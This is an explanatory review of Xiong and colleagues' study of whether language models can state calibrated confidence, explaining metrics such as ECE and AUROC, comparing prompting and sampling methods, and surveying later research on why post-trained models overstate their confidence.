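# Xiong et al. on whether language models can express their uncertainty

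## What did Xiong and colleagues measure, and how overconfident were the models?

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Miao Xiong, Zhiyuan Hu and five colleagues tested whether large language models can tell users how likely an answer is to be right. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It writes by repeating that prediction. The researchers posted the study in June 2023 and published it in 2024 at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine learning conference. They put questions to five models, told each model to give a percentage for how likely its answer was to be right, and found that these percentages were much higher than the share of answers that were right.

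Confidence elicitation means getting an estimate from a model of how likely its answer is to be right. Xiong and colleagues do this without retraining the model or looking inside it. A verbalized confidence is one that the model states in its output, usually as a percentage. A model is overconfident if its average stated confidence is higher than its accuracy.

### Why rely on the text alone?

A language model assigns a probability to every token it might write next, and researchers had used these probabilities to measure models' confidence with some success. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, large models' probabilities matched how often the options were right. The models could also give a useful probability that one of their own answers was true. This method is white-box,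 meaning that it uses information from inside the model. Kadavath and colleagues worked at Anthropic, on Anthropic's own models, whereas someone who paid for access to GPT-4 in 2023 got text without token probabilities.

Access to token probabilities would not have been enough to measure a model's confidence in a claim, because they give the likelihood of the next word, not of the claim being true. A model has to split its probability between "Washington", "George Washington, the first US president" and every other phrasing of the same answer, so each phrasing can have a low probability even if the model is close to certain of the fact.

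Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) made this argument in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* and introduced the idea of verbalized confidence. They got GPT-3 to express its confidence by fine-tuning it (training it further) on about 10,000 arithmetic questions, each with a suitable confidence attached. Fine-tuning requires computing power, labelled examples and a kind of access that the seller of a model may not offer. Xiong and colleagues also had models write their confidence, but without fine-tuning them. Their method is black-box, meaning it uses only the text going into and coming out of the model.

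### What makes a confidence score good?

There are two separate jobs here, and a score can do one well and fail completely at the other.

One job is calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual illustration: out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, 80 should be right. Formally, a model is perfectly calibrated if

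$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

Nobody can check that exactly with a finite number of answers. The standard workaround is to sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

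$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here n is the number of answers, M is the number of bins, and B_m is the set of answers in bin m. Say a model answers 100 questions. It gives 90% confidence to 40 answers and gets 20 of them right, a gap of 0.4 between confidence and accuracy. It gives 80% confidence to the other 60 and gets 48 right, a gap of zero. Its ECE is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.16, whereas a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of zero.

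The other job is failure prediction: telling right answers from wrong ones by their confidence scores. The usual measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a name that comes from wartime radar and explains nothing. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) has a better description, as a bet. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins. With ties counting half, the formula is

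$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[s_i^+ > s_j^-] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i^+ = s_j^-]\Bigr)$$

where the right answers have scores s⁺, the wrong answers have scores s⁻, n₊ and n₋ are their numbers, and the bold 1 equals one if the condition in brackets holds and zero if it doesn't. A value of 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip.

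One result from the study shows why a single metric is not enough. Xiong and colleagues gave GPT-4 the school mathematics word problems in GSM8K and told it to write out its reasoning before answering, a technique called chain of thought. GPT-4 got 93.6% of the problems right and gave 100% confidence for every answer. All the answers fall into one bin, so the ECE is |0.936 − 1.00| = 0.064, which looks excellent. But every pairing of a right answer with a wrong one is a tie, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5, and the confidence scores can't help a user find the 64 wrong answers in every 1,000.

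If GPT-4 had written "93.6%" every time, its ECE would have been zero and its AUROC would still have been 0.5. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy has zero calibration error on any dataset, so anyone who knows the average accuracy can get a perfect calibration score without looking at the questions.

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by ranking its answers well but being badly calibrated. Suppose a model gets half its answers right and states 95% confidence for each right answer and 90% for each wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, the best possible score, but its ECE is 0.475. As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes, AUROC depends only on the ranking, so inflating every confidence by the same amount leaves it unchanged. How useful ranking is depends on the deployment,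 though the same paper treats it as the less useful property. Someone who only wants to send doubtful answers to a human reviewer could use this model successfully by sending every answer below 95%, but its stated confidences are too inaccurate for working out an expected loss.

The Brier score tries to cover both jobs. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

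$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and stating 50% every time gets 0.25. The score penalizes confident errors heavily, but it also improves when a model makes fewer errors. GPT-4's constant 100% on GSM8K scores 0.064, and a constant 93.6%, equal to its accuracy, would score 0.060. Both are far below 0.25, but neither separates right answers from wrong ones. A Brier score therefore needs to be compared with what a constant guess would get on the same answers.

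Xiong and colleagues reported ECE, AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve, but not the Brier score. They calculated the precision-recall area twice, once for finding right answers and once for finding wrong ones. These figures are easy to misread because chance alone would produce a value equal to the share of right or wrong answers in the data. Vicuna, one of the weaker models, scored 0.964 at finding its own wrong answers on GSM8K, mostly because it got almost everything wrong. Its AUROC on the same problems was 0.521, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

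### The models, the questions and the prompt

The five models were GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, LLaMA 2 70B from Meta, and Vicuna 13B, a small model that other researchers had fine-tuned from Meta's earlier LLaMA. "70B" and "13B" mean 70 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. GPT-3 has 175 billion.

The questions came from eight existing datasets, which the authors sorted into five kinds of task:

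- Arithmetic: GSM8K and SVAMP, both made of word problems.
- Commonsense reasoning: StrategyQA and Sports Understanding.
- Symbolic reasoning: Date Understanding and Object Counting.
- Professional knowledge: the professional law part of MMLU, a large collection of exam-style questions.
- Ethical knowledge: the business ethics part of MMLU.

For their baseline, Xiong and colleagues used a "vanilla" prompt, which asked the model to read a question and give an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. They told the model that the confidence indicates how likely it thinks its answer is to be true, specified the output format, and forbade any explanation. In their sample exchange, the question is how many bolts of fiber a robe takes if it needs 2 bolts of blue and half that much white, and the model's entire reply is "3, 85%". They compared this baseline with more elaborate prompts, repeated sampling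 and ways of combining the samples.

### How overconfident were they?

| Model | Average ECE | Lowest and highest ECE on one dataset | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.520 | 0.323 to 0.827 | 0.513 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.461 | 0.170 to 0.760 | 0.525 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 0.436 | 0.262 to 0.718 | 0.564 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.377 | 0.224 to 0.660 | 0.551 |
| GPT-4 | 0.180 | 0.085 to 0.310 | 0.627 |

The average gap was 0.377 or more for every model except GPT-4, so those models' stated percentages were close to worthless as probabilities. GSM8K was the worst dataset for all five models.

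None of these ECE values shows that a model was *over*confident. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so an underconfident model can score just as badly. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to judge its own answers as true or false and used the probability of "True" as its confidence. On questions easier than its training questions, the model was badly underconfident, with an average gap of 0.384, about the same as GPT-3.5's figure in the table.

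Xiong and colleagues used reliability diagrams, which plot the accuracy in each bin against the confidence, to see whether the models were overconfident or underconfident. A perfectly calibrated model would follow the diagonal, but these models fell well below it, which means they were overconfident. They also plotted how often the models gave each percentage. The values were mostly multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%, which the researchers likened to the way people talk about confidence. Many wrong answers had a confidence of 100%.

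That narrow range also explains much of the AUROC column. If nearly all answers have one of about five confidence values, many pairs of right and wrong answers are tied, and ties pull the score towards 0.5. Of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, only two had an AUROC above 0.7, and five were below 0.5, where the wrong answers had slightly higher confidence than the right ones.

GPT-3.5's stated confidence hardly changed with the difficulty of the questions, judging by an estimate from its accuracy and ECE. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding ECE and accuracy gives the average confidence. GPT-3.5 got 28% of GSM8K right with an ECE of 0.66, which implies an average confidence of about 94%. On business ethics it got 67% right with an ECE of 0.234, which implies about 90%. The estimates for the other three datasets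 with published accuracies also fall between roughly 90% and 95%. Accuracy more than doubled from the hardest of these datasets to the easiest, but confidence was, if anything, slightly higher where the model did worst.

This matters for the study's claim that calibration and failure prediction both improve as models become more capable. The table's ECE ranking fits that claim, with GPT-3 worst at 0.520 and GPT-4 best at 0.180. But if models all give a confidence of about 90% whatever the question, the one that gets more answers right will have the lower ECE. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this for the simplest case. With a constant confidence q and an accuracy a below it, ECE is q − a, which shrinks as a rises even though the model's confidence hasn't changed. In the paper's 40 comparisons between pairs of models, larger accuracy gaps also went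 with larger apparent calibration gaps, with a correlation of −0.67. When the comparison was limited to questions that both models got right or both got wrong, the ranking often reversed. GPT-4's lower ECE is therefore good evidence that its answers are more accurate than GPT-3's, but much weaker evidence that it is better at judging when they are right.

AUROC is the better measure of self-knowledge, since a model can't raise it merely by getting more answers right while saying 90% to everything. By this measure, the trend is real but small. Xiong and colleagues describe the rise from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as an improvement of about 22%, which is the relative change from 0.513 to 0.627. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, so GPT-4 covered about a quarter of the distance between them. The trend is also inconsistent, as LLaMA 2 did better than GPT-3.5. GPT-4's average depends heavily on one dataset,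 GSM8K, where it scored 0.81. Without that dataset, its average is 0.60.

That 0.81 is also a reason to treat the worked example with caution. With the vanilla prompt, GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.31 on GSM8K and was decent at flagging its own errors. With chain of thought, its ECE fell to 0.064 but it lost that ability, so the change looks like pure improvement if ECE is the only measure.

### How far do the numbers carry?

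The vanilla prompt is an odd way to use a language model, because it bars reasoning. GPT-3.5 scored 28% on GSM8K under this prompt and 80.3% once it was allowed to reason step by step. Its average confidence of about 94% without reasoning was still far too high, since a well-calibrated model would have averaged closer to 30%. But the ECE of 0.66 was measured under the vanilla prompt, so it does not carry over to a user who lets the model reason first.

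The choice of questions matters in the same way. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* stresses that calibration is a property of a confidence score and a dataset together. If the questions are harder and the model expresses confidence as it did before, the ECE goes up. An average over these eight datasets therefore may not hold for others.

All of the questions also had a single correct answer that Xiong and colleagues could check against a key. They left summaries and open-ended questions to future work, where it isn't obvious what it would mean for a whole paragraph with one percentage attached to be "right". The models date from 2023 and are several generations behind those in use now. Greater accuracy since then doesn't guarantee better confidence scores. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) lists GPT-4.1 among the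 models that were highly accurate but poorly calibrated.

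## Which ways of asking gave better confidence scores?

Xiong and colleagues split confidence elicitation into three choices: how to word the prompt, how to get several answers to the same question, and how to combine those answers into one score. Their baseline uses the vanilla prompt and a single answer. Asking the same question several times helped most with telling right answers from wrong ones, especially in arithmetic. Better prompts mostly helped calibration, though some of that improvement came from higher accuracy rather than better confidence estimates.

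### Wording the prompt

The researchers tried four alternatives to the vanilla prompt:

- Chain of thought asks for the reasoning first.
- Self-Probing puts the question and the model's answer into a separate chat and asks how likely that answer is to be correct. People often find other people's mistakes more easily than their own, and the researchers hoped that models would too (the bias of models towards their own answers is the subject of *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026)).
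- Multi-Step asks for a confidence in each step of the reasoning and multiplies them.
- Top-K asks for several guesses, each with a probability. It comes from Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, who took the idea from psychology: people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives before they respond.

Multi-Step multiplies the model's confidence in each step, so splitting the same solution into more steps lowers the overall score. At 95% confidence per step, five steps give 0.95⁵ = 0.77 and ten give 0.60. The multiplication also assumes that errors in different steps are independent.

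Here is how GPT-3.5 did on five datasets with three of the prompts. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE.

| Dataset | Vanilla | Chain of thought | Top-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 28%, 0.66 | 80.3%, 0.10 | 22.8%, 0.196 |
| Date Understanding | 47%, 0.48 | 73.2%, 0.23 | 33.3%, 0.261 |
| StrategyQA | 65.8%, 0.26 | 67.9%, 0.22 | 61.3%, 0.140 |
| Professional law | 45.5%, 0.44 | 51.7%, 0.37 | 42.2%, 0.167 |
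| Business ethics | 67%, 0.23 | 61%, 0.30 | 67.0%, 0.124 |

On GSM8K, chain of thought cut ECE from 0.66 to 0.10, mainly because accuracy rose closer to the model's stated confidence. AUROC got worse, falling from 0.65 to 0.55. Adding ECE to accuracy, as before, puts average confidence at about 94% without reasoning and 90% with it. On the other four datasets, the same estimate changes by two points or less. On business ethics, reasoning lowered accuracy by six points and ECE rose by seven. Yang and colleagues describe this relation, ECE = q − a, for comparisons between models, and here it also holds within a single model.

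This explanation doesn't fit Top-K, although Xiong and colleagues apply it there as well as to chain of thought. Top-K lowered ECE on all five datasets without beating the vanilla prompt's accuracy on any of them. It made GPT-3.5 state lower confidence. On GSM8K, average confidence with Top-K was at most 42%, less than half the vanilla figure, because average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE.

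How much Top-K helped is less certain, because the paper has two sets of Top-K scores for GPT-3.5. One has an ECE of 0.196 on GSM8K and 0.261 on Date Understanding, and the other has 0.398 and 0.401. Even with the higher GSM8K figure, average confidence could be at most 63%, so the point about lower confidence still holds. The ranking of the prompts might not hold, because Top-K's average ECE over the five datasets is 0.178 with one set and 0.246 with the other, compared with 0.250 for chain of thought.

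No prompt was best in every case. Top-K did best on GPT-3.5, while Self-Probing had the most consistent advantage on GPT-4. Compared with chain of thought, Multi-Step lowered GPT-3.5's ECE on three datasets and raised it on two, including from 0.10 to 0.22 on GSM8K. Telling the model that it was "a cautious GPT" or "a confident GPT" made almost no difference, though the cautious version had a slightly higher ECE (0.281 against 0.274).

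Later studies also found little to gain from elaborate prompts. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), which tested small models on questions about medical images, found that only variants of Top-K consistently improved the calibration of stated confidence. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), Del, Kängsepp and colleagues tried six ways of asking on three models that write long reasoning before they answer. A plain request had the best AUROC in science subjects, at 0.772, and came within 0.02 of the best in mathematics and the humanities.

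### Asking more than once

A model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If they agree, that is some evidence that the answer is right. Xiong and colleagues' Consistency score is the share of M samples that match the answer in question:

$$C_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y}]$$

where Ỹ is the answer and Ŷᵢ is sample i. Suppose five samples give 12, 12, 12, 15 and 9. The answer 12 has a Consistency of 3/5 = 0.60.

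The researchers got their samples by repeating the prompt, rephrasing the question, or adding a misleading hint such as "I think the answer should be" followed by a random answer. The hints are based on an analogy with people, who are more likely to stick to an answer when they are sure of it.

Asking GPT-3.5 the same question five times with chain of thought raised its AUROC on GSM8K from 0.548 to 0.927, the biggest improvement in failure prediction in the study. AUROC rose only from 0.522 to 0.656 on professional law and from 0.598 to 0.608 on StrategyQA.

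Repetition averaged an AUROC of 0.730 over five datasets, compared with 0.696 for misleading hints, 0.692 for rephrasing and 0.564 for a single stated confidence with chain of thought. Xiong and colleagues overstate the results when they write that sampling also "consistently" beat stated confidence on calibration. Repetition had a slightly worse ECE than stated confidence on StrategyQA (0.233 against 0.220), and rephrasing had a far worse one on GSM8K (0.352 against 0.101).

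Arithmetic probably benefits much more because a calculation can go wrong in many ways, so wrong samples tend to scatter over different numbers. A mistaken belief about the law can produce the same wrong option every time, in which case agreement between samples doesn't help identify the error.

Taking more samples doesn't solve that problem. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed runs with 50 samples per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave less consistent answers but was slightly more accurate. High agreement can therefore overstate the chance that an answer is right, much as a stated confidence of 95% can.

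### Combining the answers

Consistency ignores what the model states about its own confidence, and with five samples it can only move in steps of 0.2. Avg-Conf uses the stated confidences Cᵢ as weights:

$$C_{\text{conf}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y}]\,C_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{M}C_i}$$

Suppose the five samples above came with confidences of 90, 95, 85, 80 and 80, which add up to 430. The confidences of the three samples that answered 12 add up to 270, so Avg-Conf is 270/430 = 0.63.

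Avg-Conf is a share of the total stated confidence, not an average, so it equals 1 whenever all the samples agree, however low their confidence. For example, five samples that all answer 12 at 20% confidence get a score of 1. Avg-Conf also stays close to Consistency when all the stated confidences are high. If three of five samples agree and every confidence is between 80% and 100%, Avg-Conf is between about 0.55 and 0.65.

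Del and colleagues avoid the first problem by averaging Consistency with the mean stated confidence of the samples that gave the majority answer. The example then gets (0.90 + 0.60)/2 = 0.75, and five unanimous answers at 20% confidence get 0.60 instead of 1. In mathematics, this method reached an AUROC of 0.842 with two samples, compared with 0.814 for stated confidence alone and 0.794 for agreement alone, each with eight samples. Law was again harder, with an AUROC of 0.654 for two samples and 0.681 for eight.

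Weighting by confidence only helps to choose among answers if right and wrong answers *to the same question* get different confidences. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, tested weighted voting on nine models. Ten samples weighted by a stated 0–100 confidence matched the accuracy of about 14 samples with plain voting. The best-calibrated score they tried, a 0-or-1 self-rating, was the least useful as a weight. This is possible because a score could be perfectly calibrated while giving 95% to every answer to an easy question and 5% to every answer to a hard one, and such a score wouldn't help to choose between two answers to the same question.

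Pair-Rank drops the percentages and uses only the order of the guesses in several Top-K lists. It assigns each listed answer a probability P and assumes that answer u appears above answer v with probability P(u)/(P(u) + P(v)). It then finds the probabilities that make the observed orderings most likely:

$$\min_P \; -\sum_{i}\sum_{u,v}\mathbf{1}[u \text{ above } v \text{ in list } i]\,\log\frac{P(u)}{P(u)+P(v)} \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_u P(u) = 1$$

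If there are two answers and A ranks above B in four of five lists, the likelihood is P(A)⁴ × (1 − P(A)), which peaks at P(A) = 0.8. Pair-Rank requires the probabilities of the listed answers to add up to 1, so it assumes that one of them is right. If none is, it still divides the full 100% among wrong answers.

Xiong and colleagues compared the three methods on GPT-4, with the Top-K prompt, five samples and six datasets:

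| Method | Mean ECE | Mean AUROC | AUROC on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.120 | 0.669 | 0.844 |
| Avg-Conf | 0.115 (printed as 0.148) | 0.669 | 0.410 |
| Pair-Rank | 0.069 | 0.676 | 0.803 |

Xiong et al. write that Pair-Rank can bring ECE down to 0.028, but that is its score on one dataset, Sports Understanding. Its mean is higher, at 0.069, but still clearly the best of the three, so the claim that Pair-Rank is better for calibration holds up.

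The paper's claim that Avg-Conf is better for failure prediction has weaker support. Avg-Conf had the highest AUROC on five of the six datasets, but its score of 0.410 on GSM8K is worse than chance and lowers its mean to the same level as Consistency's, below Pair-Rank's. On GPT-3.5 with chain of thought, though, Avg-Conf scored 0.925 on GSM8K and averaged 0.745, slightly above Consistency's 0.730.

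The printed mean ECE for Avg-Conf, 0.148, is also wrong. The method's six scores average about 0.115, which puts it slightly ahead of Consistency instead of behind it.

### Would access to the model's probabilities help?

Xiong and colleagues also compared stated confidence with white-box scores built from token probabilities. They describe the gap as narrow, "0.522 to 0.605 in AUROC". They made this comparison only on GPT-3, which had the lowest average AUROC in their baseline, so it doesn't establish how large the gap is for GPT-4 or later models.

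The gap between 0.522 and 0.605 is larger than "narrow" suggests, since 0.605 is nearly five times as far above chance (0.5). The size of the gap also depended on the prompt. With Top-K, GPT-3's stated confidence averaged 0.542 over five datasets, against 0.625 for the probability of the tokens that spell out the answer. With chain of thought, the averages were 0.503 and 0.554. Neither method was good, and stated confidence with chain of thought was almost no better than chance.

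Token probabilities have less of an advantage in newer evidence. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* compared them with stated numbers and with hedging words such as "probably" across 80 models. The hedging words, which a second model converted into scores, did best on both average ECE and average AUROC. However, the researchers checked the second model's scoring only in a small experiment.

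### Why did Tian and colleagues find that stated confidence works better?

Tian and colleagues' results seem to contradict much of this. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Anthropic's Claude and LLaMA 2 70B, and found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' own probabilities. They estimated those probabilities by drawing ten answers and taking the share of the most common one, which is the same method as Consistency. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, that share had an ECE of 0.140, compared with 0.068 for a single stated probability. For GPT-4, the figures were 0.078 and 0.024.

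The difference in tasks explains much of the difference in results. Tian and colleagues tested factual recall and left open whether their findings hold for reasoning and arithmetic. Their prompt for the ten samples also allowed no explanation, so the model recalled the same fact, or the same error, each time. On GSM8K, Xiong and colleagues had the model work through the problem again for each sample, so its mistakes could differ. GPT-3.5's stated probabilities were also much less well calibrated on harder questions. With the same prompt, their ECE rose from 0.068 on trivia to 0.389 on TruthfulQA, which consists of questions that invite common misconceptions.

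The wording of the prompt also matters. Tian and colleagues asked models for their best guess and the probability that it is correct, while the vanilla prompt asks for an answer and a confidence in it. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (2024) compared the two and found that Tian and colleagues' prompt gave better calibrated scores, particularly on large models.

Then there are the metrics. Tian and colleagues report an "AUC" that is not AUROC. It measures how accurate the answers are as a user keeps only the most confident 10%, 20% and so on, which means that a more accurate model scores higher even if its ranking is no better. On this measure GPT-3.5's stated probabilities and its agreement over ten samples were almost level, at 0.879 and 0.869 on TriviaQA and 0.744 and 0.752 on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The advantage of stated confidence was in calibration, not in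 ranking. (They also describe their ECE as an average "(squared)" error, so its size may not be comparable with the absolute gaps in Xiong and colleagues' tables.)

The two papers mostly agree. In Xiong et al.'s own GPT-3.5 results, confidence from a single Top-K answer had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than confidence based on agreement among five chain-of-thought samples on law (0.167 against 0.260), StrategyQA (0.140 against 0.233) and business ethics (0.124 against 0.207). Sampling was better on average at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.730 against 0.652. The exception was arithmetic, where agreement did better on both measures. In both papers, chain of thought did little to improve calibration except where it raised accuracy.

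### What did Xiong and colleagues recommend?

Xiong et al. recommend the Top-K prompt, repeated sampling, and either Avg-Conf or Pair-Rank. They suggest Pair-Rank for uses that need the confidence score itself, such as calculating an expected loss, and Avg-Conf for catching errors. They prefer Top-K to Self-Probing partly because Self-Probing needs a second query for every answer.

The full method takes five queries per question instead of one, and the computation needed grows in proportion to the number of samples. In Xiong and colleagues' tests with up to 13 responses, the gains shrank as the number of responses grew. The two-sample method of Del and colleagues looks like the better choice for models that write long reasoning, because each extra sample from them takes a lot of computation.

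The Top-K prompt also reduces accuracy. It forbids any explanation, so the model can't work through a problem before it guesses. With one Top-K response per question, GPT-3.5 got 22.8% of GSM8K right, against 80.3% with chain of thought. Xiong and colleagues argue that combining several responses makes up for this, but when they compare the three ways of combining them, they report only ECE and AUROC, not accuracy.

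## Why do models overstate their confidence, and is it dishonest?

Xiong and colleagues suggested that models overstate their confidence because they imitate how people express confidence. Imitation probably explains part of the problem, but later work found that post-training (everything done to a model after its first training on text) makes it considerably worse. Some studies also suggest that a model can contain a better estimate of how likely it is to be right than the one it states. Stating the worse estimate is different from lying, and nobody has shown that models inflate their stated confidence to mislead.

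### Do models copy people?

The evidence that models copy people is that their stated confidence levels were mostly multiples of 5 and mostly 80% or higher. Xiong and colleagues point to similar patterns in the text used to train GPT-like models, citing *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023), a study of how expressions of certainty in a prompt affect a model's answers. They conclude only that models "might be imitating" people, and ran no experiment to test this. Round numbers are also weak evidence about overconfidence, since a model could copy the habit of rounding and still give 40% when a question is hard.

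Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tested the idea more directly, mainly on OLMo models, whose training data is public. For each question, they retrieved ten training texts that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a confidence level and the model's reply. They estimated each text's influence on the stated confidence by checking whether training on the text would change the model in a similar direction to training on the stated confidence.

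If a model bases its confidence on the subject, texts about the subject should have more influence than texts about confidence. In OLMo 2 13B, the texts about the subject had more influence in 78 comparisons for every 100 in which the texts about confidence did. In the smaller OLMo 2 7B, the figure was 142 for every 100. The larger model therefore looks more like an imitator than the smaller one, but the method is too rough to settle the matter. Xia and colleagues warn that influence scores of this kind are noisy and sometimes fail to predict the effects of retraining.

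*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reports that models state higher or lower confidence when playing roles that the training data associates with doing well or badly, even if their performance stays the same. This is some behavioral evidence that models copy their stated confidence from patterns in the training data.

### What does post-training change?

A base model has had only its initial training on text, most of it written by people. If models were overconfident only because they copy that text, base models should be at least as overconfident as post-trained ones.

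In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense compared the two. They tested six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on four-option questions from MMLU. Each model was tested in three forms: the base model, the post-trained model without the usual chat format, and the post-trained model with it. They first recorded the probability each model gave each option. Then they asked the model about each option in turn and took its confidence from the probability of the word "true", a stated percentage, or a phrase between "very low" and "very high". The table gives the average ECE over the six models.

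| Source of the confidence | Base | Post-trained, no chat format | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each option | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.548 | 0.608 |
| Stated phrase | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 |

Post-training increased the average error on every measure, and the chat format added a little more. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call post-training the root cause of miscalibration. That explanation fits the option probabilities, whose average error tripled, better than it fits the stated percentages. About two-thirds of the final error in the percentages was there before any post-training, so most of their inflation needs another explanation.

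Models may well overstate their confidence because they copy the way people write. For the same options, the base models' probability of "true" was fairly well calibrated (an error of 0.096), but the percentages they wrote were far off (0.393). Underconfidence could contribute at most 0.25 to the second error, because only one option in four was right, so some of that error must be overconfidence. A model that continues text the way people write it could easily behave like this. Because these figures cover every option, they aren't comparable with Xiong and colleagues' ECEs, which cover only the answers that the models chose.

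Post-training may push confidence up further through a common stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached random confidence scores to answers from a benchmark for reward models. When two copies of the same answer differed only in their confidence score, 7 to 10 on one and 0 to 3 on the other, the reward models consistently rated the more confident copy higher, even for answers marked as the worse of a pair.

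Leng and colleagues also showed that this bias affects calibration. They retrained a reward model to give higher scores to high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones, then used it for RLHF. On GSM8K, this lowered the ECE of Llama 3 8B by 6.44 points compared with ordinary RLHF. Adding the same confidence requests to training but keeping the original reward model worked less well.

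But a preference for high scores can't be the only cause. Ordinary RLHF worsened calibration even though its prompts didn't ask for a confidence score, so the reward model had few or no scores to favor. Perhaps a preference for assertive writing carries over to the scores, though Leng and colleagues didn't test that.

### Are models biased towards their own answers?

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found another source of inflated confidence. They placed the same answer to the same question in either the model's turn of a conversation or the user's, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. The average stated confidence was 18.1 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. The gap was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B, 11.2 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 35.4 points for Qwen3 30B.

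Models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own turn than when it appeared in the user's, the opposite of what flattery would produce. The researchers put all four options in the model's turn, and this position alone raised its confidence, even in options it would never have picked.

Their fix is to show the model its answer as if the user had suggested it, before asking how confident it is in that answer. The method needs no retraining and closely resembles Self-Probing. On MMLU, it lowered the ECE of stated percentages by 0.179 on average.

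That improvement is less impressive than it looks, because average confidence fell by almost the same amount (0.181). Three-quarters of the answers in this test were wrong by design, so nearly anything that lowers confidence would help. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues saw no clear separation between right and wrong answers overall, and they didn't report AUROC. The fix may therefore improve calibration much more than it helps catch errors.

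### What happens inside the model?

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, investigated whether a model works out its confidence when asked or has already formed an estimate by then. They showed Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, a trivia question with its own earlier answer and asked how confident it was. They then traced how the stated confidence arose inside the model.

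Gemma processes text strictly from left to right. Whatever it computes at the line break straight after the answer can't depend on a request that comes later, so an estimate at that point must have formed without being asked for. Two experiments suggest that there is one:

- Steering. The researchers took the average difference between the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally at each token) in high-confidence and low-confidence cases. Pushing the activations at the line break in the high-confidence direction raised the stated confidence, and pushing them the other way lowered it. The same change one token later did nothing.
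- Swapping. They copied the activations at the line break from a low-confidence question into the processing of a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were the same as before. The opposite swap raised it.

The effects appeared in earlier layers at the line break than at the end of the prompt, where the model writes its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model forms an estimate just after the answer, stores it and reads it out later.

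The estimate also contains information beyond token probabilities. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Kumaran and colleagues take this as a sign of a richer evaluation of the answer. But stated confidence predicted whether the answer was correct less well than the average token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75.

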